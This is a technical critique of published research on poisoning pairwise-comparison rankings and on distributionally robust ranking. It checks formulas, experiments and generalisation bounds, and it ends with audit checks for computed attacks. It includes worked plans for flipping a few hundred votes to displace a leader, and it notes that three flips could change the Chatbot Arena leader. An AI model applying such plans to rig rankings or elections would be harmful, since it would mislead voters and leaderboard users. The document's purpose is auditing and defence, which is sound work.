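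The result does allow smaller changes. Expanding the squares shows that, averaged over the clean votes, the winner's new score must still be higher than the loser's unless all the scores are tied. Individual pairs can swap places if the other pairs offset the change, and these swaps can involve the leader.

### Two items with ten votes

Suppose A has beaten B 8 to 2 and the tamperer may move up to five of the ten votes. The original gap in scores is 0.6. If the tamperer attacks those fixed scores, as in the dynamic problem, moving all five votes from A to B gives the largest loss. The count becomes 3 to 7, and B leads after retraining.

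In the static problem, the ranker anticipates the tampering. If it puts A ahead, the worst reply is again 3 to 7. If it puts B ahead, the worst reply is to give A all ten votes. The ranker does best with a tie, which has a loss of 10 for any ten votes. A tie is the best fit only when the count is 5 to 5, so the tamperer moves just three of the five votes it could change.

| Votes for A and B | Gap after retraining | Loss at original scores | Loss after retraining |
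|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 and 7 | −0.4 | 18.4 | 8.4 |

Moving more than three votes would reduce the loss after retraining, because a growing majority of the votes would then favour B. The count of 3 to 7 fails the test because the scores retrained on it have a loss of 8 × 1.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 16.4 on the ten clean votes.

### How a calculation can still reverse the ranking

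When the radius is large, the doubled step is enough to cause a reversal. As α grows, the exact solution removes two thirds of each item's surplus of wins over losses. The remaining third keeps the items in order, though their scores end up close together. A step twice as long removes four thirds of the surplus, so items that had more wins than losses end up with more losses than wins. On noise-free data with the same number of votes on every pair, this reverses the whole ranking.

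The table compares three calculations for the three-item data. "Printed formulas" means the penalty and multiplier with squares, together with the doubled step. The orders are the same whether the analyst restores the total by rescaling or projection.

| Radius | Exact solution | Doubled step only | Printed formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | A, B, C | C, B, A |
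| 0.1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | C, B, A |

At a radius of 0.01, applying the printed formulas and then projecting gives scores with a loss of 48.6 on the thirty clean votes, above the 30 that the test allows. At 0.1, projection sets all three lines that favour the true order to zero, so every remaining vote contradicts that order. Rescaling would have left about a third of the votes in favour of it.

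Reversals can also occur when the scores and the worst-case frequencies are computed over different sets. In the two-item example, the tamperer can move five votes at a radius of 0.25. If the total may change, the robust scores at this radius put A ahead by 0.157. But if the frequencies must add up to one, the worst ones for those scores are 3 to 7, which puts B ahead. Each calculation is correct for its own set, but the scores and frequencies together do not form a saddle point for either set.

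The remaining cause is the tie. When the total is fixed and the scores are equal, every list of frequencies gives the same loss. A solver looking for the worst one can return 3 to 7, 10 to 0 or anything in between, although only 5 to 5 makes the retrained ranker tie the items again. Numerical error makes this worse, because if the solver stops with A ahead by a billionth of a point, the worst-case frequencies are exactly 3 to 7. To avoid both problems, the analyst can search directly for the frequencies that maximise the loss after retraining. In the two-item example, that loss has a single peak at 5 to 5.

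It is unclear whether the code behind the published experiments follows the printed formulas. Poisoned data computed with any of these faults could still reverse a ranking, and may be a real threat, but they would not be the worst case that the theorem describes.

### The algorithm for the dynamic problem

For fixed scores, the worst distribution in a chi-squared ball has a simple formula as long as no frequency turns negative. The supplement to the 2021 paper gives an algorithm that also handles the negative case, but it uses a different set:

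½ Σ (q_ij − p_ij)² ≤ ρ Σ p_ij², with frequencies that add up to one.

This is a Euclidean ball, and unlike the chi-squared ball it allows the tamperer to put votes on a pair that had none. Its radius ρ limits the change in the frequencies to √(2ρ) times the length of p. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tested, the limit is only 0.14% of that length. For the three-item data, a radius of 0.01 in this ball corresponds to a static radius of about 0.0008.

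The method again puts a price on the change. With z_ij for half the squared residual and μ for the price, the worst frequencies are

q_ij = max(0, p_ij + z_ij/μ − η),

where η makes them add up to one. A binary search adjusts μ until the solution lies on the edge of the ball. The printed version has a minus sign in front of z_ij/μ, because Ma and colleagues turn the maximisation into a minimisation without changing the sign of the objective. Taken literally, it moves votes away from the lines with large residuals and makes the loss as *small* as possible.

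The shortcut for finding η is also unreliable, because it sorts the lines by z_ij and drops p_ij from the comparison, which is valid only if all lines start with the same frequency. Real votes never have equal frequencies on all lines, and even noise-free data have no votes on half of them. With unequal frequencies, the shortcut can return a list whose entries do not add up to one, or one that lies far outside the ball, even when ρ is tiny.

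The supplement then repeats the attack. The ranker fits scores to the altered votes, the tamperer finds the worst frequencies for the new scores, and they continue until the counts stop changing, which may never happen. In the two-item example, the tamperer responds to the original scores with counts of 3 to 7, which put B ahead. The worst response to the scores fitted to those counts is 10 to 0, which puts A ahead, and the next response is 3 to 7 again. Ma and colleagues ran only one round for the comparison with the static attack.

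### Rounding to whole votes

Ma and colleagues try rounding up, down and to the nearest whole number. Rounding to the nearest number changes each of the N lines by at most half a vote. For 64 models, these changes can add up to 2,016 votes, while three flips are enough to replace the leader on Chatbot Arena.

Rounding up is riskier on sparse data. The exact worst case gives every empty line a small fraction of a vote, which stays above zero after rescaling, so rounding up turns it into a whole vote. A noise-free ranking of 100 items has 4,950 empty lines, all of which contradict the true order, so rounding up alone adds at least 4,950 false votes. An analyst would then measure the effect of the rounding instead of the radius.

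Rounding to the nearest whole number can instead erase the attack. With thirty votes and a radius of 10⁻⁵, no count in the three-item data changes by more than a quarter of a vote, so rounding returns every count to its original value. A ranking that appears to survive an attack at a small radius may therefore have been computed from the original data.

In their 2022 follow-up, Ma and colleagues again divide by the total to avoid integer programming. They build the attack from the resulting real numbers because, they argue, the ranking stays the same. Division does preserve the ranking, but rounding to whole votes can break a near-tie in either direction. For example, if A had beaten B by 8 votes to 3, the static worst case with a fixed total would be 5.5 votes each, and any whole-vote version with eleven votes must put one of them ahead.

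To keep the total unchanged, the analyst can round every line down and then give the missing votes to the lines with the largest fractional parts. The last column of the vote table above shows the result, with one flip on each of the three pairs and A, B and C still in order. But its mean squared change is 0.00111, slightly more than the radius of 0.001 used to produce it.

The analyst therefore has to check the rounded plan against the total, the radius and the original caps b and l. If the plan violates any of these limits, the analyst can undo changes until it fits, starting with those that add least to the loss, and then refit the scores. Another option is to drop the recovered frequencies, keep the robust scores and apply the greedy rule under b and l, which gives whole votes without rounding. At or near a tie, though, the greedy plan may be one of the many that fail the saddle-point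 test.

The unrounded solution is still useful because it gives an upper bound on the harm. If the total stays at thirty, no plan within a radius of 0.001 can raise the retrained loss of the three-item data above 24.5. The rounded plan reaches 24.4, so rounding reduces the harm only slightly in this case.

### What the equilibrium theorem adds

Ma and colleagues also prove that the game between the ranker and the tamperer has a "distributionally robust Nash equilibrium". In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The proof adds up the players' worst-case losses, shows the sum is continuous and convex in their decisions, and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

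However, the game in the theorem has only one active player, because Ma and colleagues treat the tamperer's decision as a constant and let the uncertain distribution take its place. The ranker then minimises a worst-case loss, and the theorem shows that this loss has a minimum, as does any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. This guarantees that robust scores exist, but it does not provide poisoned data to which those scores are the best reply. It also leaves open whether the equilibrium is unique, whether it can be reached with whole votes and whether either algorithm finds it.

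The minimax theorem behind the saddle-point test provides the missing half. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an equilibrium in which one side moves first needs only a closed and bounded set of parameters, while swapping the order of play also needs convexity.

A saddle point also lets the analyst measure how far a computed answer is from the exact one. The worst loss over the permitted frequencies, for any scores, is an upper bound on the value of the game, and the loss after retraining on any permitted frequencies is a lower bound. With two items and equal scores, the upper bound is 10. A count of 3 to 7 gives a lower bound of 8.4, a gap of 1.6, and a count of 5 to 5 gives 10, so the gap is zero.

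## Testing the computed worst case against data

Ma and colleagues ran both attacks on simulated votes and on three sets of real votes, which concerned the ages of faces, the candidates in an Irish election and kinds of sushi. For each of seven radii from 10⁻⁶ to 1, they fitted new scores to the altered votes and compared the resulting order with a reference order. Their abstract reports that the correlation between the two orders "can be decreased dramatically". The results support this, but an auditor also needs to know how much tampering the decrease required and whether a more harmful plan was available.

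### Simulated votes without noise

Each simulation started with a random true order of 10, 20, 50 or 100 items and generated only votes that agree with it. The total number of votes could not grow (κ = 0), so the tamperer had to delete a vote for every one added. As a baseline, a random attack added new votes equal to 5% of the data and deleted 5% of the old ones. The table gives the Kendall tau between each ranking and the true order.

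| Radius | Static, 10 items | Static, 20 | Static, 50 | Static, 100 | Dynamic, 10 items | Dynamic, 20 | Dynamic, 50 | Dynamic, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random attack | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.940 | 0.954 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.976 | −0.733 | −0.758 | −0.749 | −0.769 |
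| 10⁻⁵ | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.633 | −0.824 | −0.733 | −0.758 | −0.749 | −0.757 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.000 | −0.474 | −0.920 | −1.000 | −0.733 | −0.728 | −0.667 | −0.710 |
| 10⁻³ | −0.689 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.678 | −0.733 | −0.684 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻² | −1.000 | −0.484 | −0.664 | −0.693 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.485 |
| 10⁻¹ | −0.822 | −0.747 | −0.722 | −0.746 | 0.378 | 0.453 | −0.058 | −0.640 |
| 1 | −0.911 | −0.758 | −0.774 | −0.831 | −0.422 | −0.705 | −0.881 | −0.940 |

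The static attack does little damage at small radii, then overturns most of the ranking within one or two increases in the radius. The dynamic attack does great damage at the smallest radii, little or none at some radius in the middle, and more again at the largest. Nearly every value is one that a single ranking can produce, so the table probably reports one simulated dataset for each size, with no measure of how much the results vary.

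### How many votes the radii allow

Suppose every pair has the same number of votes and all of them are true. Half of the N lines then have a frequency of 2/N each, and the other half have a frequency of zero. Moving half of each pair's votes to the false line ties every pair and changes every frequency by 1/N, so the mean squared change is 1/N². Moving all the votes changes every frequency by 2/N, so a radius of 4/N² is enough to leave no true votes.

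| Items | Radius that allows a tie on every pair | Radius that allows reversing every vote | First tested radius at which the static attack changes the order | First tested radius with a negative tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.00049 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

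With 10 items, the ranking first breaks down at a radius of 0.001, about twice what the tamperer needs to reverse every vote. With 20 items, a few pairs swap places at a radius of 10⁻⁵, which is already enough for the tamperer to tie every pair, and the ranking collapses at more than three times the radius needed to reverse every vote. With 50 or 100 items, even the smallest radius tested lets the tamperer reverse every vote.

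The simulated votes were probably not spread quite evenly. The untampered ranking of 100 items has one pair in the wrong order (its tau is 0.9996, which the table rounds to 1), which cannot happen when all votes are true and every pair gets the same number of votes. Uneven votes raise the radii in the table because the distance squares each change. But even if the standard deviation of the vote counts equalled their mean, the radii would only double, and 10⁻⁶ would still be 12 times the radius needed to fully reverse a ranking of 100 items.

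Ma and colleagues observe that false votes outnumber true ones in the altered data once tau is negative. A method that follows the votes should then reverse its ranking. The recovery condition of Agarwal and colleagues sets a similar limit for every method that estimates Bradley–Terry scores. The negative values are therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to least-squares ranking.

### Surviving the attack is not robustness

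The 10-item ranking is not safe up to a radius of 0.0001, at least when the votes are spread evenly, even though the static attack leaves it unchanged over that range. Suppose there are 240 votes on each pair of items, all matching the true order, for a total of 10,800. The leader has 2,160 wins and the runner-up 1,920. An attacker could flip 40 of the leader's wins over the runner-up, 20 of its wins over each of seven other items and 21 of its wins over the remaining item. The leader would then have 1,959 wins and the runner-up 1,960.

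The plan flips 201 votes, or 1.9% of the total. Every pair still has 240 votes, so counting wins gives the least-squares order, which now puts the runner-up first. The plan's mean squared change is 0.92 × 10⁻⁶, so it fits inside the smallest ball in the experiments.

A radius below 0.0001 also allows a complete reversal of the ranking. Suppose an attacker flips 25 votes for each place that separates two items, so 25 between neighbours and 225 between first and last. The item originally in place i then has 1,025 + 10i wins, so the last item becomes first and the first becomes last. This attack flips 38% of the votes and needs a radius of 0.000098. At almost the same radius, the static attack has a tau of 1.

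The static attack also does poorly against the random baseline. With 10 items, random changes lower tau to 0.956, while the static attack has no effect at its three smallest radii. With 100 items, random changes do more harm than the static attack at a radius of 10⁻⁶, although that radius allows the tamperer to flip every vote. Ma and colleagues do not match the number of altered votes between the attacks, so the comparison is not a fair test of either. Still, an attack that can do less harm than random changes is a poor guide to how fragile a ranking is. The static attack is probably weak for the same reason as in the three-item example, where the votes that add most to the loss draw the scores together without changing the order.

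### Faces, ballots and sushi

In the first real dataset, 94 volunteers on a crowdsourcing site saw two of 30 photographs at a time and chose the older face, making 8,017 judgements in all. The true ages are known, and about a fifth of the judgements contradict them. The second dataset comes from a 2002 election in County Meath, with 64,081 ballots and 14 candidates. Ma and colleagues turned the ballots into 652,817 comparisons and ranked the candidates by first-preference votes to get the reference order. The third is a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, which gives 221,670 comparisons. The reference is the least-squares ranking of all these comparisons, and Ma and colleagues ran the attacks on a fifth of them.

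| Radius | Age, static | Age, dynamic | Election, static | Election, dynamic | Sushi, static | Sushi, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random attack | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.715 | −0.549 | 0.473 | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.779 | −0.549 | 0.473 | 0.539 | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.366 | −0.549 | 0.582 | 0.539 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
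| 10⁻³ | −0.540 | −0.545 | −0.385 | 0.473 | −0.956 | 0.733 |
| 10⁻² | −0.655 | 0.678 | −0.473 | 0.539 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻¹ | −0.172 | −0.200 | −0.473 | 0.539 | −1.000 | 0.778 |
| 1 | −0.485 | −0.752 | −0.033 | 0.165 | −0.733 | 0.422 |

The radii are again larger than necessary. If the age judgements were spread evenly over the pairs and a fifth of those on each pair were wrong, a radius of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough to swap the two counts on every pair and so reverse every majority, but tau first turns negative at 10⁻⁴. For the election, which has 14 candidates, reversing every majority would take a radius of at most 0.00012 if the votes were evenly spread, but tau turns negative at 0.001.

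The attacks on the election and sushi data alter comparisons one at a time, but someone tampering with ballots would have to alter or add whole ones. A voter who ranks all 14 candidates supplies 91 comparisons at once, and each sushi ranking supplies 45. Some of the altered counts may not correspond to any set of ballots, so the computed harm may overestimate what this kind of tampering could do.

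Some of the paper's other measures are also unreliable. At radii of 0.01 and 0.1, the static attack completely reverses the sushi ranking, so the true favourite must be tenth. But the paper reports a reciprocal rank (one divided by the true favourite's position) of 0.25, which would put the favourite fourth.

### Why tampering sometimes improves the ranking

At a radius of 10⁻⁵, the static attack *raises* tau on the age data from 0.687 to 0.779, reducing the number of photograph pairs in the wrong order from 68 to 48 out of 435. On the election data, the same attack at a radius of 10⁻⁴ reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from 24 to 19 out of 91. The random attack also improves the age ranking.

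This is possible because tau measures agreement with the reference order, which the tamperer does not know. If the untampered ranking already differs from that order, tampering can raise or lower tau. There is more room for improvement in the election, because first-preference votes and pairwise comparisons measure different things. A candidate who is few people's first choice can still beat most rivals one against one. In the sushi data and the simulations, the untampered ranking matches the reference almost perfectly, so no attack can improve it noticeably.

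To measure how far tampering moved a ranking, an auditor should compare it with the ranking from the untampered data. Agreement with the true ranking measures accuracy instead, and for most real datasets the true ranking is unknown.

### Why a larger budget sometimes does less harm

With 20 items, the dynamic attack reverses most of the ranking at a radius of 10⁻⁶ but leaves it intact at 0.01. Anything the tamperer may do at 10⁻⁶ is also allowed at 0.01, so the highest possible loss cannot fall as the radius grows. Tau can still recover because the attack maximises loss, and the plan with the highest loss may change the order less than a plan with a lower loss.

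Ma and colleagues instead explain the pattern by comparing the radius to a regularisation coefficient, which trades bias against variance. The comparison does not fit well, because the ranker in the dynamic attack fits the altered votes rather than minimising the worst case. They also describe the curve of tau as U-shaped, although in the simulations it mostly rises and then falls.

The results at small radii are harder to explain. In the chi-squared ball, a radius of 10⁻⁶ lets the tamperer move at most 0.07% of the votes and none onto an empty line, so votes without noise would stay without noise. The Euclidean ball in the supplement does allow votes on empty lines, but very few. With 10 items and evenly spread votes, neighbouring scores are 0.2 apart, and a radius of 10⁻⁶ can close less than 0.01 of that gap. Yet the reported tau is −0.733, so 39 of the 45 pairs swapped places. Tau is also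 the same at four radii that span a factor of a thousand, as if the radius had no effect.

An exact solution is very unlikely to produce these numbers. A likely cause is the faulty shortcut in the supplement, which can return frequencies far outside the ball even when the radius is tiny. Rounding may also have contributed if the pairs had few votes. The harmless result at radius 0.01 is more plausible, because for 20 items with evenly spread, noise-free votes, the exact worst case in the supplement's ball at that radius pulls the scores closer together without changing their order.

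The static results have a similar problem at large radii. The values of −1 for 10, 20 and 50 items fail the saddle-point test, so they cannot come from an exact solution.

### Speed

The timing results are more convincing. As the number of items increased from 10 to 100, the time for the static calculation rose from 0.07 to 200 milliseconds, and the time for the dynamic one rose from 0.03 to 56 milliseconds.

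The number of votes does not affect the running time, because the calculation works with one frequency per line. The static attack took about 0.1 milliseconds on the election data and 1.2 milliseconds on the age data, even though the election data contain 81 times as many comparisons. The age data have more than twice as many items. Mistakes in the formulas, such as squares in place of fourth powers, also hardly change the running time. The experiments support the claim that replacing whole votes with frequencies makes the problem quick to solve. They provide little evidence about how few votes it takes to change a ranking, because they did not include a search for the smallest harmful change.

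### Aiming for a particular winner

The 2021 attacks disrupt a ranking without promoting a particular item. In their 2022 follow-up, Ma and colleagues tried to move a chosen item to first place while keeping the others in order. They attacked least-squares ranking and Rank Centrality, which runs a random walk that tends to step from losers to winners and scores each item by how often the walk visits it. There was no limit on how many votes the tamperer could change, but the comparison was fairer than in 2021 because each baseline changed as many votes as the new method did.

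On the election data, the least-squares ranking came out exactly as planned in all 12 tests, including those where the tamperer could see only part of the votes or only the final order. On the age data, the chosen item came first in 14 of 15 tests, but the rest of the ranking bore little resemblance to the intended order, with a tau between 0.01 and 0.34. An operator might notice such a large disturbance below the top item.

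The result tables leave out how many votes each success required. In one simulated example, Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between the original and altered counts and take it as a sign that the changes were minor. But a high correlation is weak evidence of minor changes when some lines have far more votes than others. If half the lines had 1,000 votes and half had 100, adding or removing 20 votes at random on every line would still leave a correlation of about 0.999.

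One version of the attack on Rank Centrality, in which the tamperer plans the changes using an irreversible random walk, failed in all 12 election tests and in 10 of the 15 tests on the age data. Ma and colleagues suggest that irreversible walks could help a ranker resist attacks. But the ranker was the same in every test, and the other version of the attack succeeded against it in all 12 election tests. The failures therefore show that planning this attack with an irreversible walk works badly, and they aren't evidence that the ranker is hard to manipulate.

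### Tampering while votes come in

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, raise a more basic objection to the earlier work, including their own. They argue that past records often cannot be altered. For example, nobody can change the result of a finished match, and a third party cannot rewrite a cast ballot. They therefore study a tamperer who can only add false votes while votes are still being collected, without knowing which genuine votes will follow.

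This objection rules out every attack in the 2021 simulations. They set κ to zero, which stops the total from growing, so an attacker who cannot delete anything cannot add anything either. The objection matters less to an auditor who uses deletions to test how much a result depends on a few records, since that test makes sense even if nobody could delete them. An insider at the organisation that holds the database may also be able to do more than an outsider.

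Tampering by adding votes can require many false votes. In the simulation, 10 items had 744 genuine votes. The tamperer could add five votes in each of 75 rounds, but acted only when it observed the latest genuine vote, which happened 80% of the time. It therefore added about 300 false votes, or 40% of the genuine total. The equivalent figures are roughly 3,600 false votes (45%) for the age data and 26,000 (4%) for the election.

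With these numbers, the new method put the chosen item first in all six tests of least-squares ranking on the real data. A greedy baseline, which only added wins for the chosen item, put it first in four tests and second in the other two. Against Rank Centrality, the new method succeeded six times and the greedy baseline twice.

Another baseline added any vote that agreed with the intended order. It never put the chosen item first, but on the age data its least-squares rankings were closer to the intended order than the new method's, with a tau of 0.64 against 0.55 for the easiest target. The strongest attack again depends on how harm is measured. Ma and colleagues add that a successful plan could be used on a real election, but this is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, the election was not decided by pairwise comparisons.

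### Checks for a computed attack

Most of the problems above would have come to light through simple tests, which an auditor can run on any computed worst case:

- Solve small cases by trying everything. With three items and ten votes on each pair, flips can produce only 11³ = 1,331 different sets of counts. Four items give about 1.8 million, which a computer can still refit one by one. The results give the true maximum loss and the fewest flips that displace the leader.
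- Convert the radius into votes before running the attack, with the formula that links the two. A radius near 4/N² allows so much tampering that a changed ranking is no surprise.
- Run a random attack and a greedy attack with the same number of changed votes. Repeat the random one many times, because a single run may be lucky. For an audit of first place, the greedy attack should aim at the leader's lead over each challenger, not at the loss.
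- Check the budget again after rounding.
- Report the loss and the ranking separately. The useful figures are the loss before and after refitting, the tau with the untampered ranking and the new position of the former leader. If the maximum loss falls as the radius grows, the solver has failed. If tau rises, it may not have.
- Apply the saddle-point test to a static solution, using the altered frequencies before rounding.
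- Allow only changes that the tamperer could make. If the records are fixed, this means additions only, and if the comparisons come from ballots, it means whole ballots.

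## What the generalisation bounds promise

A generalisation bound limits how far a result computed on a sample can be from the result for the population it was drawn from. In ordinary machine learning, the result is a model's average loss, or risk. In DRO, it is the worst-case risk, the highest average loss over all distributions within the radius. The worst case computed from one set of votes depends partly on who happened to vote, and the bound is meant to limit how large that effect can be.

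### Two theorems and where they come from

Ma and colleagues state two such bounds for ranking. Write R(θ, P) for the worst-case risk of the scores θ in a Wasserstein ball of radius α around the population P, and R(θ, P_N) for the same quantity around a sample of N records. By their Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2t²), every set of scores satisfies

R(θ, P) ≤ R(θ, P_N) + (24J + t)/√N.

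t sets the confidence level, and t = 1.22 gives 95%. J, called Dudley's entropy integral, measures how varied the possible loss functions are. To compute it, one counts how many functions it takes to approximate all the others to within a distance u, takes the square root of the logarithm of that count, and integrates the result over u. The theorem also gives a bound in the other direction, with two small extra terms.

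Theorem 4 concerns the scores θ̂ that minimise the worst-case risk on the sample. With probability at least 1 − η, their worst-case risk on the population exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

48J/√N + 48 · Lip · diam²/(α√N) + 3√(log(2/η)/(2N)).

Here diam is the largest distance between any two possible records. Lip is the Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit of distance between records.

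Both results are special cases of theorems about learning in general that Lee and Raginsky (2017) proved in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*. Ma and colleagues set the order of the Wasserstein distance to 2 and the largest possible loss to 1. The original theorems assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution and that both the distances between records and the loss are bounded. The one from which Theorem 4 follows also assumes a finite Lipschitz constant.

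Ma and colleagues' version of Theorem 3 differs from Lee and Raginsky's in some details. Both versions take a minimum over λ, the weight on a penalty that replaces the limit on tampering. The best λ depends on the data, so Lee and Raginsky's proof has to cover every whole-number λ at once, which adds the two extra terms in both directions. Ma and colleagues keep these terms in the companion bound but drop them from the bound above, where their proof covers only a single λ fixed in advance. A defender needs the bound above, so Lee and Raginsky's version is safer to use. Ma and colleagues also define the population's worst-case risk with a ball centred on the sample, which would make the two sides of the comparison identical, whereas Lee and Raginsky centre the ball on the population.

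### Putting numbers into Theorem 4

For 100 items, N is 9,900. The middle term is then about 482 · Lip · diam² at a radius of 0.001 and about 0.48 · Lip · diam² at a radius of 1.

To judge these numbers, one needs the largest possible loss, since no scores can exceed the best achievable risk by more than that. In the set-up of Ma and colleagues a record is a frequency q between 0 and 1, and its loss is q times half the squared residual. The diameter is therefore 1. Noise-free votes on 100 items produce scores that are 1.98 apart from first to last, so suppose the ranker allows gaps of up to 2. Residuals then reach 3, the largest loss is 4.5, and Lip is also 4.5. (A largest loss of 1, as in the printed theorem, would limit every gap to 0.41. Even the three-item example has a gap of 0.87.)

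J is also too large. Even if each score can only be 0 or 2, 100 items allow 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 choices of scores that differ by more than a constant shift. The losses of any two choices differ by at least 4 on some ordered pair, so approximating every loss to within less than 2 takes a separate function for each choice. J is therefore at least 2√(log(2¹⁰⁰ − 1)), or about 16.7. The table gives each term as a multiple of the largest possible loss.

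| Term | Radius 0.001 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, 48J/√N | at least 1.8 | at least 1.8 |
| Radius | 482 | 0.48 |
| Confidence, at 95% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The bound is uninformative in both columns because the complexity term alone exceeds the largest possible loss for every ranking of up to 316 items, whatever the radius. Ruling out high frequencies would not help, because it shrinks the largest loss and the complexity term by the same factor.

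The radius term depends on what α means. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues limits the mean squared change to α, so the Wasserstein radius is √α. The 482 then falls to about 15, which is still far too high.

The factor 1/α comes from the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint. Lee and Raginsky show that the best multiplier is at most Lip/α, so the proof has to cover a wider range of multipliers when the radius is smaller. This is a weakness of the proof, because learning with a tiny ball should be almost as easy as learning without one. They also give a simpler bound that works better at small radii. If the loss of the ordinary, non-robust fit has Lipschitz constant Lip, the fit's excess worst-case risk is at most its ordinary excess risk plus Lip · α. At a radius of 0.001, this adds 0.001 · Lip, whereas Theorem 4 adds 482 · Lip.

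With 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages distances instead of squared distances, the radius disappears from Lee and Raginsky's bound altogether.

### What counts as a sample

The assumption of independent draws fits rankings badly. Ma and colleagues first use N for the number of comparisons, but in the theorems N is n(n − 1), the number of ordered pairs of n items. These pairs, 9,900 of them for 100 items, are a fixed list rather than a sample from a larger population. Their frequencies are not independent either, because they must add up to one.

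Oddly, a million new votes on the existing pairs would not improve the radius and confidence terms, because N would stay the same. But adding a 65th model to a leaderboard of 64 would reduce both terms by 1.5%, even if nobody had voted on that model.

The natural fix is to treat each vote as a record. Ma and colleagues do this in one proposition in their appendix, representing a vote as a list with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everyone else. Flipping a vote moves it by 2.83, the largest possible distance between two votes. If score gaps again go up to 2, Lip is also 2.83.

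For the 57,477 votes of the Chatbot Arena release, a ball just large enough to allow three flipped votes has a 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.020 in this version. The radius term is then 222, while the largest loss is only 4.5. Bringing the term below 4.5 would take about 140 million votes. The 1-Wasserstein bound is much tighter, but its terms still add up to at least 4.3.

Even then, votes are only roughly independent, because one person may cast many of them and a ranked ballot supplies dozens of comparisons at once. A tamperer's votes are not drawn from the population.

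### Whom the bound serves

If the bound in Theorem 4 is small, a ranker who trains robustly on clean votes will do nearly as well as possible against the worst distribution near the population. Lee and Raginsky illustrate the benefit with records drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and two rules to choose from. The safe rule always has a loss of 1. The risky rule has no loss for records below 1 and a large loss, say 100, from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks the risky rule, because no training record reaches 1. Robust training also accounts for the possibility that part of the highest record's weight moves up to 1. With a 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.05 and ten records, it picks the safe rule about 99.9% of the time.

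Theorem 4 does not cover the scores of the ranker in the poisoning problem, because that ranker fits ordinary least squares to votes that someone has already altered. The theorem also does not show that an attack computed on one set of votes would work on another.

Theorem 3 comes closer because it covers every set of scores, including the ordinary ones. Together with its companion, it limits how much of the computed worst-case loss could be due to chance in the sample. But it concerns only the size of the loss, so the attack that causes the largest loss in the population may differ from the computed one and may leave the ranking unchanged.

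A larger radius gives a smaller bound on the distance from the best achievable worst case, but that worst case itself gets worse, so the smaller bound is not evidence of a better result. For rankings, the best scores at a large radius are nearly tied, which makes them easy to learn but useless.

### Choosing the radius from sampling theory

Most DRO guarantees instead require the analyst to choose a radius large enough for the ball around the sample to contain the population distribution with high probability. When it does, the true risk of any model is at most its worst-case risk over the ball.

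The difficulty is how large the Wasserstein ball must be. *Concave Certificates* (2026) says its radius must be of order N^(−1/d) for records with many numerical features, where N is the number of records and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Lee and Raginsky give the exponent as −p/d for a distance of order p, which agrees only when p is 1.

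They use such a radius to move a model from one setting to another. They measure the distance between samples from the two settings, add an allowance for the sampling error in each, and train against the worst distribution within that total distance. The approach needs a sample from the target setting. An operator with a small set of trusted votes could measure its distance from the rest in the same way. However, the proof covers changes in the features of labelled records, and votes have no features.

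Votes fall on a finite list of pairs, so their sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, but the list is long enough that the error is still large. If the Chatbot Arena votes came from a population spread evenly over all 4,032 ordered pairs, the observed frequencies would typically differ from the true ones by about 11% in total variation, or about 6,000 votes. A ball that size would contain the population, but it would be about 2,000 times too large for auditing a tamperer who needs to flip only three votes.

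Later work avoids the bad dependence on dimension by requiring only that the worst-case risk be at least the true risk for every model under consideration, even if the ball does not contain the population. This helps because averages of a limited family of losses converge much faster than whole distributions do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a bound of this sort that holds for all decisions at once, with a radius that shrinks as N^(−1/2), so halving the radius takes four times the data regardless of the number of features.

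*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves the same rate for problems with n variables whose feasible region has at most about nᵏ corners, with an error of order √(k log n / N). The result does not cover rankings directly, because limiting each of 100 scores to an interval gives a box with 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

The same work bounds how much the loss of an ordinarily trained model can rise when the distribution shifts. If the transport cost of moving a record is the square of the distance it moves, the average loss changes by at most the Lipschitz constant times the square root of the total transport cost. The proof pairs up the records of the two distributions, uses the distance within each pair to bound the change in loss, and then replaces the average distance with the root of the average squared distance, which is never smaller. That last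 step makes the bound loose for tampering, which moves a few votes a long way. For three flips on Chatbot Arena, with score gaps up to 2, the bound is 0.058, while the average loss at fixed scores can change by at most 0.0002. Using the average distance instead gives a bound of 0.0004.

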